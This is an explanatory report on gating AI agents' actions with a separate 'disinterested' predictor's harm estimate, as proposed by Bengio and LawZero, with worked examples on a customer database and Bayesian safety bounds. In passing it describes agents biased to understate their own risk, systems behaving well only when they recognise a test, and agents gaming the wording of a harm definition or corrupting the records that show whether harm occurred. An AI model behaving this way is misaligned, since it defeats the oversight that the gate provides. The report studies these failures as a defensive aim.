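# Using a predictor's estimate of harm to decide how much autonomy an AI agent gets

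## What the gate is and who proposed it

A gate, which most of the literature calls a guardrail, is a rule that blocks an AI agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, has developed the proposal with colleagues since 2024. In their version, the estimate comes from a separate AI system called the predictor. It outputs the probability that a statement is true, and its developers do not train it to bring about any outcome.

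Suppose a firm lets an agent maintain its customer database. The agent corrects addresses, merges duplicate accounts and deletes old records. It makes 10,000 changes a year, and a person approves each one before it runs. The firm has decided in advance what counts as harm, for example a change that destroys or exposes customer data beyond repair. This yes-or-no outcome is the harm event, H.

With a gate in place, the agent proposes a change a in a context x, which covers the state of the database and the history of the task. Ordinary program code, outside the agent's control, queries the predictor for the probability of H if the change runs. The code compares the answer with a fixed limit, the action threshold C, and blocks the change if

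P(H | x, a) > C.

With C at 0.001, the gate allows a street name correction with an estimate of 0.00001 and blocks a bulk merge of 3,000 accounts with an estimate of 0.02. Designers must decide separately what happens after a block. In a simulation in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the agent had to pick from the remaining actions, and the run ended if the gate had rejected all of them. The firm would more likely send the blocked merge to a person.

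### One change or a standing permission

The rule above covers one change at a time. The firm must also make a larger decision about whether to drop the human approval. Dropping it would be an autonomy expansion, which is a lasting change that lets an agent do more, run longer or act with less human approval. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to limit what an agent can do wrong, including narrowing its scope of action and shortening its planning horizon. An autonomy expansion loosens limits of this kind.

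In principle, the firm can use the same test to decide whether to drop the approval. It estimates the probability of harm if it does so, and keeps the approval if that probability is too high. In practice, this estimate is very different from the one for a proposed merge. The predictor can take every line of a merge into account, whereas the expansion covers a year of changes that the agent has not yet proposed, perhaps including some of a type it has never made before.

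Small risks also add up. If each of the 10,000 changes has a 0.0001 probability of causing a harm event, all of them pass a threshold of 0.001. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm event in the year is about 63 percent.

The firm's record of harmless changes includes only changes that a person reviewed and approved. Once the firm removes the approval step, changes that this person would have refused will also reach the database unless the gate stops them. A clean record under approval is therefore weaker evidence of how the agent would behave alone than it seems.

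### Why the agent does not estimate its own risk

The firm could do without a second system by having the agent estimate the risk of its own changes, since the agent already has the context. But the agent's estimate would then decide whether it gets to act. Low harm estimates would let it finish more changes, so if developers reward it for finished changes, training will favour agents that give low estimates, even if nobody intends this.

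Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treat this as one case of a wider problem they call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They trace it to two current training practices. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, from which it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that human raters like, which rewards outputs for their effects on people. Both practices would affect an ordinary chatbot used as a monitor just as they affect the agent, so adding a second system is not enough unless it is trained differently.

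One difference is in the training data, where Bengio and colleagues want to keep the statement "someone claimed x" separate from the statement "x". If a note in the firm's log reads "this deletion is safe", the predictor should learn that an employee wrote those words on a certain date, and should still assign a probability to whether the deletion was safe. They call this step contextualization, and they specify what it must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm.

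The other difference is the training signal. Updates may depend only on a fixed dataset and the predictor's starting assumptions, so what happens after someone uses a prediction never affects training. The authors call this property consequence invariance. They call a predictor trained this way disinterested, because nothing in its training gives it a stake in the effects of its predictions.

The condition also forbids choosing future predictors by how their deployment turned out. If a firm tried five predictors and kept the one that blocked the fewest merges, it would be selecting for low harm estimates by hand, which would bring back the pressure that the separation was meant to remove.

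A disinterested predictor can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they allow that an honest predictor errs when it has too little data, bad starting assumptions or too little computing power. Someone can also build a system that is not disinterested around a predictor that is. If a program queries the predictor about a thousand possible actions and carries out the one most likely to raise revenue, that program is an agent, even though the predictor inside it is neutral. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees do not rule out such use.

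A forecast can also change the event it predicts, as a published election forecast may. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that users ask about an imagined world in which the predictor does not exist or has no influence.

### What the number means

The merge of two particular accounts happens only once, so a harm probability of 0.002 for that merge is a degree of belief, not a frequency. A predictor that outputs 0.002 assigns the harm the same probability as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 500.

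The predictor should update these beliefs as evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. A theory here is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data, including when harm occurs. For example, the predictor might consider two theories. In the first, the merging routine is sound and one merge in 1,000 causes harm. In the second, the routine has a bug and one merge in ten causes harm. Before seeing any evidence, the predictor gives the bug a probability of 10 percent, which is called its prior. Then 20 merges run without harm. The probability of such a run is 0.98 if the routine is sound and 0.12 if it has the bug. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the run under that theory, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The bug now has a probability of about 1.4 percent, which is called its posterior.

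When the harm estimate is averaged over the two theories, the 1.4 percent chance of a routine that ruins one merge in ten adds about 0.0014 to it, which is enough on its own to block a merge when C is 0.001.

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, if it gives each of 5,000 changes a 0.002 probability of harm, about ten should turn out harmful. The gate needs a calibrated predictor that also separates dangerous changes from harmless ones. If ten of the firm's 10,000 yearly changes cause harm, a predictor that outputs 0.001 for every change is perfectly calibrated, but a gate built on it would treat a corrected street name the same as a bulk deletion.

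In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state the gate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of harm. They take the log-odds of harm if the system releases an output, subtract the log-odds if it withholds the output, and block the output when this excess is greater than a limit α. The subtraction sets aside danger that would exist whatever the system did. Log-odds also make small probabilities easier to compare. If releasing an output raises the chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, the risk doubles and the excess is about 0.69. A rise from 0.500 to 0.501 adds the same 0.001 to the probability, but the excess is only 0.004. A "no prediction" symbol replaces a blocked output and can trigger a safe fallback.

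### How the proposal developed

Rules that block actions based on their probability of harm are older than Bengio's proposal. Researchers who study planning under uncertainty call them probabilistic shielding, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. They point out that their own bounds do not require knowing the true model of the environment, which nobody has for a firm's customers, staff and software, let alone for the wider world.

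The idea started with a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, in which Bengio proposed keeping every explanation that is plausible given the data and rejecting an action if any of them predicts serious harm. If the correct explanation is among those kept, any action it predicts to be seriously harmful will be rejected. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Bengio himself identified missing the correct explanation as the really serious danger, because the predictor can then be confidently wrong.

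In August 2024, Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* added the case for checking every action as it arises. Tests before release are spot checks, which can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. An AI system may pass because the test did not include the dangerous situation, or because the system recognised the test and behaved well while it lasted.

The post introduced the Bayesian oracle paper, in which Bengio and colleagues formalized the idea. They treated harm as a yes-or-no event and proved upper bounds on its probability when the true theory is unknown. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published the paper in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues had set out a research plan for the predictor, which they called Scientist AI, in the paper on superintelligent agents.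 They listed gating as one of its three uses, along with helping human scientists and making research on more capable AI safer.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to carry out the plan. From the start, LawZero said that Scientist AI would serve as the gate. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that the system would run alongside an agent and block actions whose estimated risk was too high. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported initial funding of $30 million and a team of over a dozen researchers. A later account gives the funding as $40 million, which is consistent if that figure is in Canadian dollars.

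Bengio also said at the launch that the AI behind the gate has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A weaker predictor could fail to recognize the purpose of a clever action. If he is right, a gate for the strongest agents needs a predictor trained at the same scale as those agents. He said LawZero first had to demonstrate the method to raise the money to train one.

The Predictor paper of summer 2026 added an argument that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. It names agentic extensions as a direction of current research.

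These are large gaps for the firm with the database. The most likely way for its gate to fail is probably an honest mistake about an unusual merge. The firm would also be running an agent, a predictor and the code connecting them, but the 2026 argument covers only the predictor. The mathematics in both papers concerns single actions or released predictions, and neither paper contains a theorem that extends it to a standing permission.

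LawZero has grown quickly since. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that it had about 40 staff in July, and that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail tool that could attach to existing models, though it hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. The money is meant to pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

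Results for the gate have lagged behind the funding. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. Later that month, LawZero's *Research* page described three papers, none of which reports a prototype or a trial of the gate. The one with new experiments concerns whether language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activations. In early December, LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development. The only published trial of the gate is therefore the simulation in the Bayesian oracle paper, a game with ten possible actions that is small enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly.

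## Defining the harm and the question put to the predictor

Before the predictor's number can mean anything, the firm has to decide which event counts as harm, over what period, and what alternative it is comparing the change with. For the customer database, it might write the harm event H as follows:

*Within 30 days of the change, the firm loses at least one customer record beyond recovery or discloses one outside the firm.*

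H must be a statement that turns out to be true or false. Bengio and colleagues give "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as a valid statement and "Red is the best color" as an invalid one, because it expresses a preference. "The merge went badly" has much the same problem. The firm's H has a deadline and an outcome that someone can look up, so two auditors who inspect the database after 30 days should usually agree on whether the outcome occurred.

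### How the wording changes the answer

Suppose the agent proposes to merge 3,000 accounts, and the predictor estimates a 0.02 chance that the merge causes H. If the firm had defined H as "at least one customer record contains an error", the estimate might be 0.3, because in a batch that large the merging routine could easily confuse two people who share a name. A gate built on that definition would block most merges. If the firm had defined H as "the firm loses more than 100 records", the estimate might be 0.0005, and the merge would pass a threshold of 0.001 even though it could still delete 50 customers' records. The predictor's beliefs about the database are the same under all three definitions.

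The period matters just as much. Suppose the firm keeps backups for 90 days, and a merge overwrites a record on 1 March without anyone noticing. The firm can still restore the record on 31 March, when H's 30 days run out, so H is false. The record is lost for good at the end of May, when the last backup containing it is deleted. To catch such losses, the period has to be longer than the time the firm keeps its backups.

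A longer period also includes more harm from other causes. The firm makes about 820 changes every 30 days. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing H, the other changes alone give H a probability of about 0.008 over that period. With the threshold at 0.001, the gate would block every change, even a correction to a street name. Over a year, this background risk would rise to almost 0.1.

The firm could avoid the problem by limiting H to the records that the change edits. The street name change would pass again, but the gate would miss side effects, such as a merge that triggers a script that deletes another customer's orders. The firm could instead keep the broad H and subtract the background risk, roughly as the 2026 paper does.

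Bengio and colleagues consider larger harms than a lost record. One example is an AI system taking actions that "meaningfully" reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Another is a chatbot causing severe mental-health harm to N users who were healthy at the start. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningfully" and how large N is.

These harms would also require many wrong safety judgments that fit together, which is the case the 2026 safety argument covers. A single bad merge is enough to cause the firm's H, so the firm's gate depends on the predictor being accurate about each merge.

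### Total risk or added risk

The threshold C applies to the absolute probability of harm, the measure that Bengio and colleagues used in 2025. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replaced it with the excess log-odds of harm, which in simplified notation is

logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)).

The trained predictor outputs a probability, Q. The context c contains the details of the query and, if the designers want, a history of earlier queries. Logit is another name for log-odds.

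The output in the paper's definition is a prediction, such as a price forecast that will move the market once people read it. Before the gate makes its comparison, the surrounding code searches for a forecast that stays at least approximately correct after people react to it. For the firm, "release" means the proposed change runs, and "withhold" means it doesn't.

The "withhold" term applies to one output only. The rule for every other output is unchanged, so if the gate stops a merge and the agent tries a different one an hour later, the new merge goes through the same gate. The predictor has to account for such later attempts when it estimates the risk of withholding.

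A probability of exactly zero would make the log-odds infinite, so Bengio and colleagues replace probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with fixed values, ε and 1−ε. If the risk of withholding is below ε, the choice of ε affects how large the excess looks.

The table compares the two rules on four changes, using invented probabilities. The absolute rule blocks a change if the probability of harm is above 0.001. The excess rule's limit, α, is 0.69, which corresponds to about a doubling of the odds. The archive in the last row is a separate database, and H for that row covers only the archive's records.

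| Proposed change | Risk if withheld | Risk if it runs | Excess log-odds | Absolute rule | Excess rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a street name | 0.00800 | 0.00801 | 0.001 | blocks | allows |
| Merge 3,000 accounts | 0.008 | 0.028 | 1.27 | blocks | blocks |
| Replace a stolen password | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.54 | blocks | allows |
| Delete old records in a quiet archive | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 1.61 | allows | blocks |

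The excess rule does better on the street name and much better on the password, where the absolute rule would leave a thief with access to the database. The archive is harder to judge because the deletion makes harm five times as likely, but the risk remains small enough that a firm might reasonably accept it.

The excess rule is weaker against slow deterioration. Suppose an agent makes ten changes in a row that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.5. Each has an excess of about 0.41, so all ten pass, but together they raise the probability of harm from 0.0001 to about 0.0057. The absolute rule would have stopped the sixth change because it includes the risk from the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable releases can add up to a larger effect, and they leave the link between individual releases and their combined effect to be established in a real deployment.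 A firm could apply both rules, with the absolute limit set well above the normal background risk.

### Making a change or seeing one

The word "do" in the formula marks an intervention. The predictor estimates how likely harm would be if someone made the change run, which can differ a lot from how often harm has followed such changes.

Suppose the database is in good order on half of all days and in poor order on the other half. The reviewer approves a merge on 90 percent of the good days and 10 percent of the bad ones. On a good day, the risk of harm is 0.0005 without a merge and 0.001 with one. On a bad day, it is 0.01 without a merge and 0.02 with one. A merge doubles the risk on either kind of day.

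In the firm's log, harm followed only 0.29 percent of merges, because most ran on good days, and 0.91 percent of days without a merge, because most of those were bad days. A predictor that only compared these two rates would give an excess of −1.14, which wrongly implies that merging protects the database. On a day picked at random, the risk of harm would be 1.05 percent if the firm forced a merge to run and 0.53 percent if it prevented the merge. The excess is then 0.70, and the gate blocks the merge.

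The gap disappears if the context c includes the state of the database, because the predictor can then compare only days when the database was in good order. It returns whenever the reviewer acted on something that c leaves out, such as a phone call from the IT department. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to learn to answer questions about interventions, and they suggest training it on examples written in this form. Adding an intervention to a query may change the probabilities the predictor assigns to future events, but not to past ones. For example, running a merge today can't make it more likely that the database was in good order yesterday.

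The question also needs a premise that could be true. If the context describes a customer table as empty and the proposed change merges 3,000 accounts in it, the conditional probability is undefined, and any answer would be consistent with the training objective. Bengio and colleagues want the gate to reject such queries as unsafe. They suggest it could also reject queries with extremely improbable premises, because a capable agent with conflicting instructions might find a loophole in them.

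### When H has more than one meaning

The firm's H is written in ordinary language, so it is open to interpretation. Suppose a merge combines the accounts of a father and son who share a name and an address, and each can now see the other's orders. On a broad reading, the firm has disclosed a record outside the firm, because the son doesn't work there, but on a narrow reading it hasn't, because "discloses" refers only to leaks to strangers.

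A Bayesian predictor doesn't have to pick one reading. It can treat the intended meaning as one more unknown and give each reading a probability based on the evidence, such as the firm's privacy policy and how people normally use the word. Suppose H covers only the records in the merge, so that there is no background risk to subtract. The merge has a 0.03 chance of causing harm on the broad reading and 0.0005 on the narrow one. If the predictor gives the broad reading a probability of 30 percent, the averaged estimate is

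0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.009,

which is well above the threshold of 0.001. The gate blocks the merge even though the predictor thinks the narrow reading is more likely.

This protection weakens as the dangerous reading becomes less probable. At 1 percent, the average falls to about 0.0008 and the merge passes. A stricter procedure in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues has the predictor generate the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. For the merge, that probability is 0.03 as long as the broad reading counts as plausible, whether its weight is 30 percent or 1 percent. However, a far-fetched reading can then block harmless work, so someone has to decide how unlikely a reading must be before the gate excludes it.

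Both methods fail if the predictor has excluded the reading the firm intended. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that a predictor has semantic coverage if it never confidently excludes the intended reading unless the data rule it out. They assume that a predictor with enough data and computing power will have this property, and they recommend testing the assumption on any real system. The firm could run one of their tests by rewording the question or translating it and checking whether the probability stays the same.

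### Why people have to choose H

The predictor can work out what the firm probably meant, but the firm may never have thought about fathers and sons. In that case it had no intention to discover, and somebody has to decide whether such a mix-up is bad enough to count. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that people should make. They neither try to resolve it nor promise that their predictor would converge on moral truth. They also say that an H able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

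They think their approach can tolerate an imperfect H, because H affects only the gate and the safety analysis. Nobody trains the predictor to avoid H, so training doesn't reward it for exploiting gaps in the wording. Their approach does require training the predictor on enough questions of the kind the gate uses, so a firm that rewrites H completely may need to train it further.

If developers reward the agent for finished changes, training will favour changes that get around the wording of H. For example, the agent could blank out the phone numbers in old accounts instead of deleting the accounts. The firm would lose the data but keep every record, so on a literal reading H would not have occurred. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared this difficulty to drafting laws, where people who stand to gain from a loophole work hard to find one. The firm should expect to revise H as it discovers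 damage that the wording missed. The agent might also corrupt the records that show whether H occurred, and better wording would not prevent that.

### When blocking is not safe

In the 2026 definition, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option. This is reasonable for a predictor that declines to answer a question. They note that the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstaining carries its own risk, and that a gate on an agent's actions needs a safe default action or policy.

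Doing nothing is a good default for most database changes. A wrong address, for example, can stay wrong until a person looks at it. But suppose the agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new system and has deleted some of the originals. The risk of harm might be 0.05 whether it continues or stops, so the excess log-odds are zero and the gate lets it continue. Restoring the old system from a backup might reduce the risk to 0.001, but the gate compares the proposed step only with taking no step, which leaves this option out.

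In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that after a rejection, the system could hand over to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower limits, or defer to a person. Neither helps much if the situation gets worse faster than the simpler AI or the person can respond.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026) that a guardrail should learn what to do instead of refusing. In their example, a self-driving car approaches an obstacle at speed and crashes if the guardrail only blocks the agent's steering command. They borrow their solution from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, where a safety filter replaces a dangerous command with a safe one.

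Their method starts from a margin, a number that measures how far the world is from failure and turns negative when failure occurs. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation z is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the guardrail does its best from then on:

V(z) = max over policies [ min over times t of margin(sₜ) ],

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and sₜ is the state of the world at time t. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guardrail scores each proposed action in the same way, by the smallest margin that would follow it. If the score is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail substitutes the action with the highest score.

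One shopping run shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. An unguarded agent built on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have succeeded. It then removed one costing $14.47. This lowered the total but made failure certain two steps before checkout, because the agent had two removals left and the cheapest pair of items it could end up with cost $50.99. It finished with $118.98 in the cart. With the trained guardrail, the final total was $40.94.

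Pandya and colleagues built this guardrail, called ReGuard, from a Llama model with one billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning in simulators that showed the result of each action. In the shopping test, it stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts. The three Llama models used for comparison did so for four or five, and GPT-4o, a much larger model without special training, also did so for seven. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably.

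The driving test gives stronger evidence. A simulated car moved at constant speed, and the model chose to steer left, steer right or go straight based on a written description of the road. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A guardrail with access to the exact state of the simulation succeeded in 85.2 percent, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight points. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5 percent. Newer models with full reasoning might do considerably better.

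ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover. It recognized only 56 percent of the proposed actions from which it later failed to recover as unsafe. A gate that relies on a recovery plan can likewise let a risky change through because it overestimates the chance of undoing it.

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a conventional guardrail trained to detect whether the next action would cause a crash. This guardrail could only stop the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate because a stopped run can't crash, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely helped, since the alarm usually came too late for any steering to avoid the obstacle. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, and it had the highest success rate with all three agents it protected.

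In a last experiment, the guardrail, ReGuard, could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers told ReGuard which way the car should steer, so the experiment tested whether it could persuade the driver. When it stepped in only at dangerous moments, safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. With a driver who ignored advice unless it sounded urgent, they rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. ReGuard adapted its wording to the driver, and for this one it stressed the danger and put the direction in capital letters.

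This behaviour is useful in a car, but Bengio and colleagues want to keep behaviour like it out of the predictor. Pandya and colleagues reward ReGuard for what happens after it acts, and it learned to influence a listener to get a better result, so it is an agent by the definitions in the 2026 paper. A firm could let a system like ReGuard propose the recovery action and have a disinterested predictor estimate the risks of taking that action, continuing and stopping, though nobody has tested this combination. For the half-finished move to a new system, the gate would then compare three options and could choose the backup.

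The firm would also need somewhere to train the recovery system. Pandya and colleagues rely on simulators that reliably show whether an action led to harm, and they acknowledge that many fields lack such simulators. A copy of the database would work well for lost records, because the firm could run a merge on it and count how many were missing. It would work less well for disclosure, which depends on who sees the data and what they do with it. ReGuard learns to avoid one fixed kind of failure, so if the firm later decided that the father and son should count, it would probably have to retrain the recovery system.

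## Estimating the probability of harm when the true model is unknown

After the firm defines H, the predictor must estimate its probability without knowing the true theory of how the database, its scripts and its users behave. Several theories may fit the firm's log equally well but make different predictions about the next merge. In the Bayesian oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues look for an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, using quantities that a predictor could in principle compute without knowing which theory that is.

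The problem can be explained with a committee of wise people. Their theories all fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose a committee of twenty has to judge a merge. Nineteen members put the chance of harm at 0.001 and one puts it at 0.60. The average is about 0.031, which is below the threshold C of 0.05, so the merge runs even if the member who said 0.60 is right. If the committee uses its highest estimate instead, the true probability can't exceed that estimate, because one of the members is right.

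The drawback is that any member can now veto a merge, so one who believes that all merges are disastrous can block them all, as a far-fetched reading of H could. Real theories differ in how well they fit the data, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability and exclude sufficiently implausible ones from the gate's decision.

### From a theory to a harm probability

A theory has to be specific enough to give every possible observation a probability. For an agent, an observation consists of the state of the world, the action, the state that follows and the reward. The harm probability under a theory τ is a sum over the states s′ that could follow:

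P(H | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) · P(H | s′).

Suppose a theory gives a merge a 0.95 chance of going well, a 0.04 chance of overwriting a phone number and a 0.01 chance of deleting an order history. If overwriting the number counts as harm with probability 0.1 and deleting the history counts with probability 1, the probability of harm is 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.014.

The last factor, P(H | s′), can come from records of whether harm occurred. It can also come from a language model that applies the firm's written rules to the outcome, though Bengio and colleagues warn that such a model may be unreliable.

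The averaged estimate is the sum of each theory's harm probability weighted by its posterior probability. The cautious alternatives use a single theory that is still plausible and predicts a lot of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove one result for data from an unchanging process and a more useful one for data from a changing process.

### When the data are independent

In the simpler case, every observation comes from the same fixed process and none affects the next. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate. The proof uses a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob, which says that if the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability one. If the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each theory with a positive prior has a positive chance of being drawn. Convergence must then hold with probability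 one for each of these theories, because a failure for any of them would have a positive probability overall, which would contradict the theorem.

The odds shift faster when the theories' predictions differ more. If the merging routine is faulty and ruins one merge in ten, where a sound one would ruin one in 1,000, the log-odds in favour of the fault grow by about 0.37 per merge on average. Starting from odds of one in a million, the faulty-routine theory would reach even odds after about 38 merges, nearly four of them harmful. But two theories that make the same predictions about every change so far keep the same relative odds, however long the log gets. If they differ only about merges across two countries' databases, the firm learns nothing about which is right until someone runs such a merge.

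Bengio and colleagues use the convergence result to justify a simple rule. They multiply each theory's posterior by its harm probability, pick the theory with the highest product, and use that theory's harm probability as the estimate. They show in Proposition 3.3 that after enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability.

The chosen theory has the highest product of posterior and harm probability, so its product is at least as high as the true theory's. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the chosen theory's posterior can't be higher, so its harm probability must be at least as high as the true theory's.

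The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough, and the firm can't tell from its log whether it has enough. Once it does, the true theory is the most probable one, so the firm could read the exact harm probability off that theory and would not need the product rule. The rule is more interesting as a precaution before then, but the proposition guarantees nothing at that stage. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.02 and a harm probability of 0.60, and a false theory has a posterior of 0.90 and a harm probability of 0.02. The products are 0.012 and 0.018, so the rule picks the false theory and gives an estimate of 0.02, when the true harm probability is 0.60.

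### When the data change over time

The firm's data are not independent, because staff members repair scripts, the agent adapts to earlier results, and the gate affects which changes run. Bengio and colleagues prove a second set of results that allows for such dependence. In these results, a theory describes a whole sequence of observations, and earlier observations can influence later ones.

The true theory no longer has to win in this setting, but its posterior is unlikely to collapse. The argument follows the inverse of that posterior, W. Suppose the merging routine really is faulty and the predictor starts with a probability of 0.10 for the fault, so W is 10. The next merge is harmless with probability 0.9, which raises W to 10.99, and harmful with probability 0.1, which lowers it to 1.09. The average is

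0.9 × 10.99 + 0.1 × 1.09 = 10,

exactly where W started. Bayes' rule guarantees that W never rises on average if the data come from the true theory.

Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the share had more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting price, a buyer could sell it at that point and make money on average. The chance must therefore be one in twenty or less. Ville's inequality is the general form of this result, and it implies Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

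If δ is 0.05 and the fault is real, the probability assigned to the faulty-routine theory should fall below 0.005 in at most 5 percent of cases. This happens soonest after 30 harmless merges in a row, which has a probability of about 4.2 percent if one merge in ten causes harm.

The guarantee can't be much stronger. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories that differ only on their first prediction. Suppose the firm tests a new script once. A sound script always passes, a faulty one passes 5 percent of the time, and later changes reveal nothing more about it. If the prior probability of a fault is 1 percent, a pass lowers it to about 0.05 percent. If a faulty script happens to pass, its estimated probability of being faulty stays at that level however much data the firm collects.

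Proposition 4.3 gives the simplest resulting upper bound on the probability of harm. The bound is the highest product of any theory's posterior and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. This is often too high to be useful. For example, if the highest product is 0.012, the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 2.4, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

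Bengio and colleagues get a better bound by first deciding which theories are plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a running total of the posteriors. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction κ of the running total up to and including it. Their paper calls this cutoff α, but this report already uses α for the limit on excess log-odds. The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

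Using a running total keeps the set from being empty. If a million theories each had a posterior of one in a million, a plain cutoff of 0.01 would exclude them all. With a running total, the first theory in the ranking is always included, because its running total is just its own posterior.

According to Propositions 4.4 and 4.5, if κ is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times. The cautious bound is then never lower than the true harm probability, for any action at any time. The true theory is likely to stay in the set because its posterior is unlikely ever to fall below κ (Proposition 4.2), and every theory with a posterior of at least κ is in the set, since the running total never exceeds 1.

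### One merge under each rule

Suppose the agent proposes to merge accounts from a recently acquired shop into the firm's database, and the predictor considers three theories. Under the first, the two systems are compatible, and the probability of harm from the merge is 0.001. Under the second, the merge routine sometimes confuses customers who share a name, and the probability is 0.02. Under the third, the merge triggers an old script that deletes order histories, and the probability is 0.60. The theories' posterior probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, respectively.

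The averaged estimate is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0145.

For the cautious bound, the second theory makes up 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2 percent, of its running total, and the third makes up 2 percent of its own. A cutoff of 0.1 keeps only the first theory. Lowering it to 0.05 adds the second, and lowering it to 0.01 adds the third. The product rule for independent data picks the third theory because its product, 0.012, is the highest.

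| Rule | Harm estimate | C = 0.05 | C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged estimate | 0.0145 | allows | blocks |
| Cautious bound, κ = 0.1 | 0.001 | allows | allows |
| Cautious bound, κ = 0.05 | 0.02 | allows | blocks |
| Cautious bound, κ = 0.01 | 0.60 | blocks | blocks |
| Product rule | 0.60 | blocks | blocks |

With κ at 0.1, the "cautious" bound is far less cautious than the average because it excludes the theory with the deleting script, which the average always gives some weight. But the average can be the same for a merge that is slightly risky under every theory and one that is probably fine but possibly catastrophic.

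The firm still has good reason to average. If the posteriors are calibrated, about 1.45 percent of merges like this one cause harm. The firm can multiply that figure by the cost of the damage and compare the result with the benefit of the merge. The cautious bound is more useful when the firm doubts the prior, because its guarantee requires only that the prior gave the true theory enough weight.

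In 2026, Bengio and colleagues based their gate on an average, the posterior probability of harm. Their predictor approximates this probability, and they suggest leaving a safety margin for approximation errors. Their safety theorem also measures danger relative to the posterior, not the true theory. They say the theorem doesn't establish whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect a hazard. The cautious bound was meant to address this problem.

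### How small the cutoff has to be

With a cutoff of κ, the guarantee applies to theories whose prior was above κ/δ. When δ is 0.05, a cutoff of 0.01 covers theories with a prior above 0.2, and at most four theories can have one that high. A cutoff of 0.05 or 0.1 covers none, since it would require a prior above 1. So of the three cautious bounds in the table, only the strictest, with a cutoff of 0.01, has a 95 percent guarantee, and only if the true theory's prior was above 0.2.

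If the true theory's prior is one in a million, κ has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even one in a million is high for a prior. Bengio suggested in 2024 halving the prior for each extra bit in a theory's description, which gives simpler theories higher priors. A prior of one in a million then corresponds to a description of about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. A 100-character theory would have a prior of roughly 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. A more compact language would shorten descriptions, but a complete description of a firm's software and customers would still be very long.

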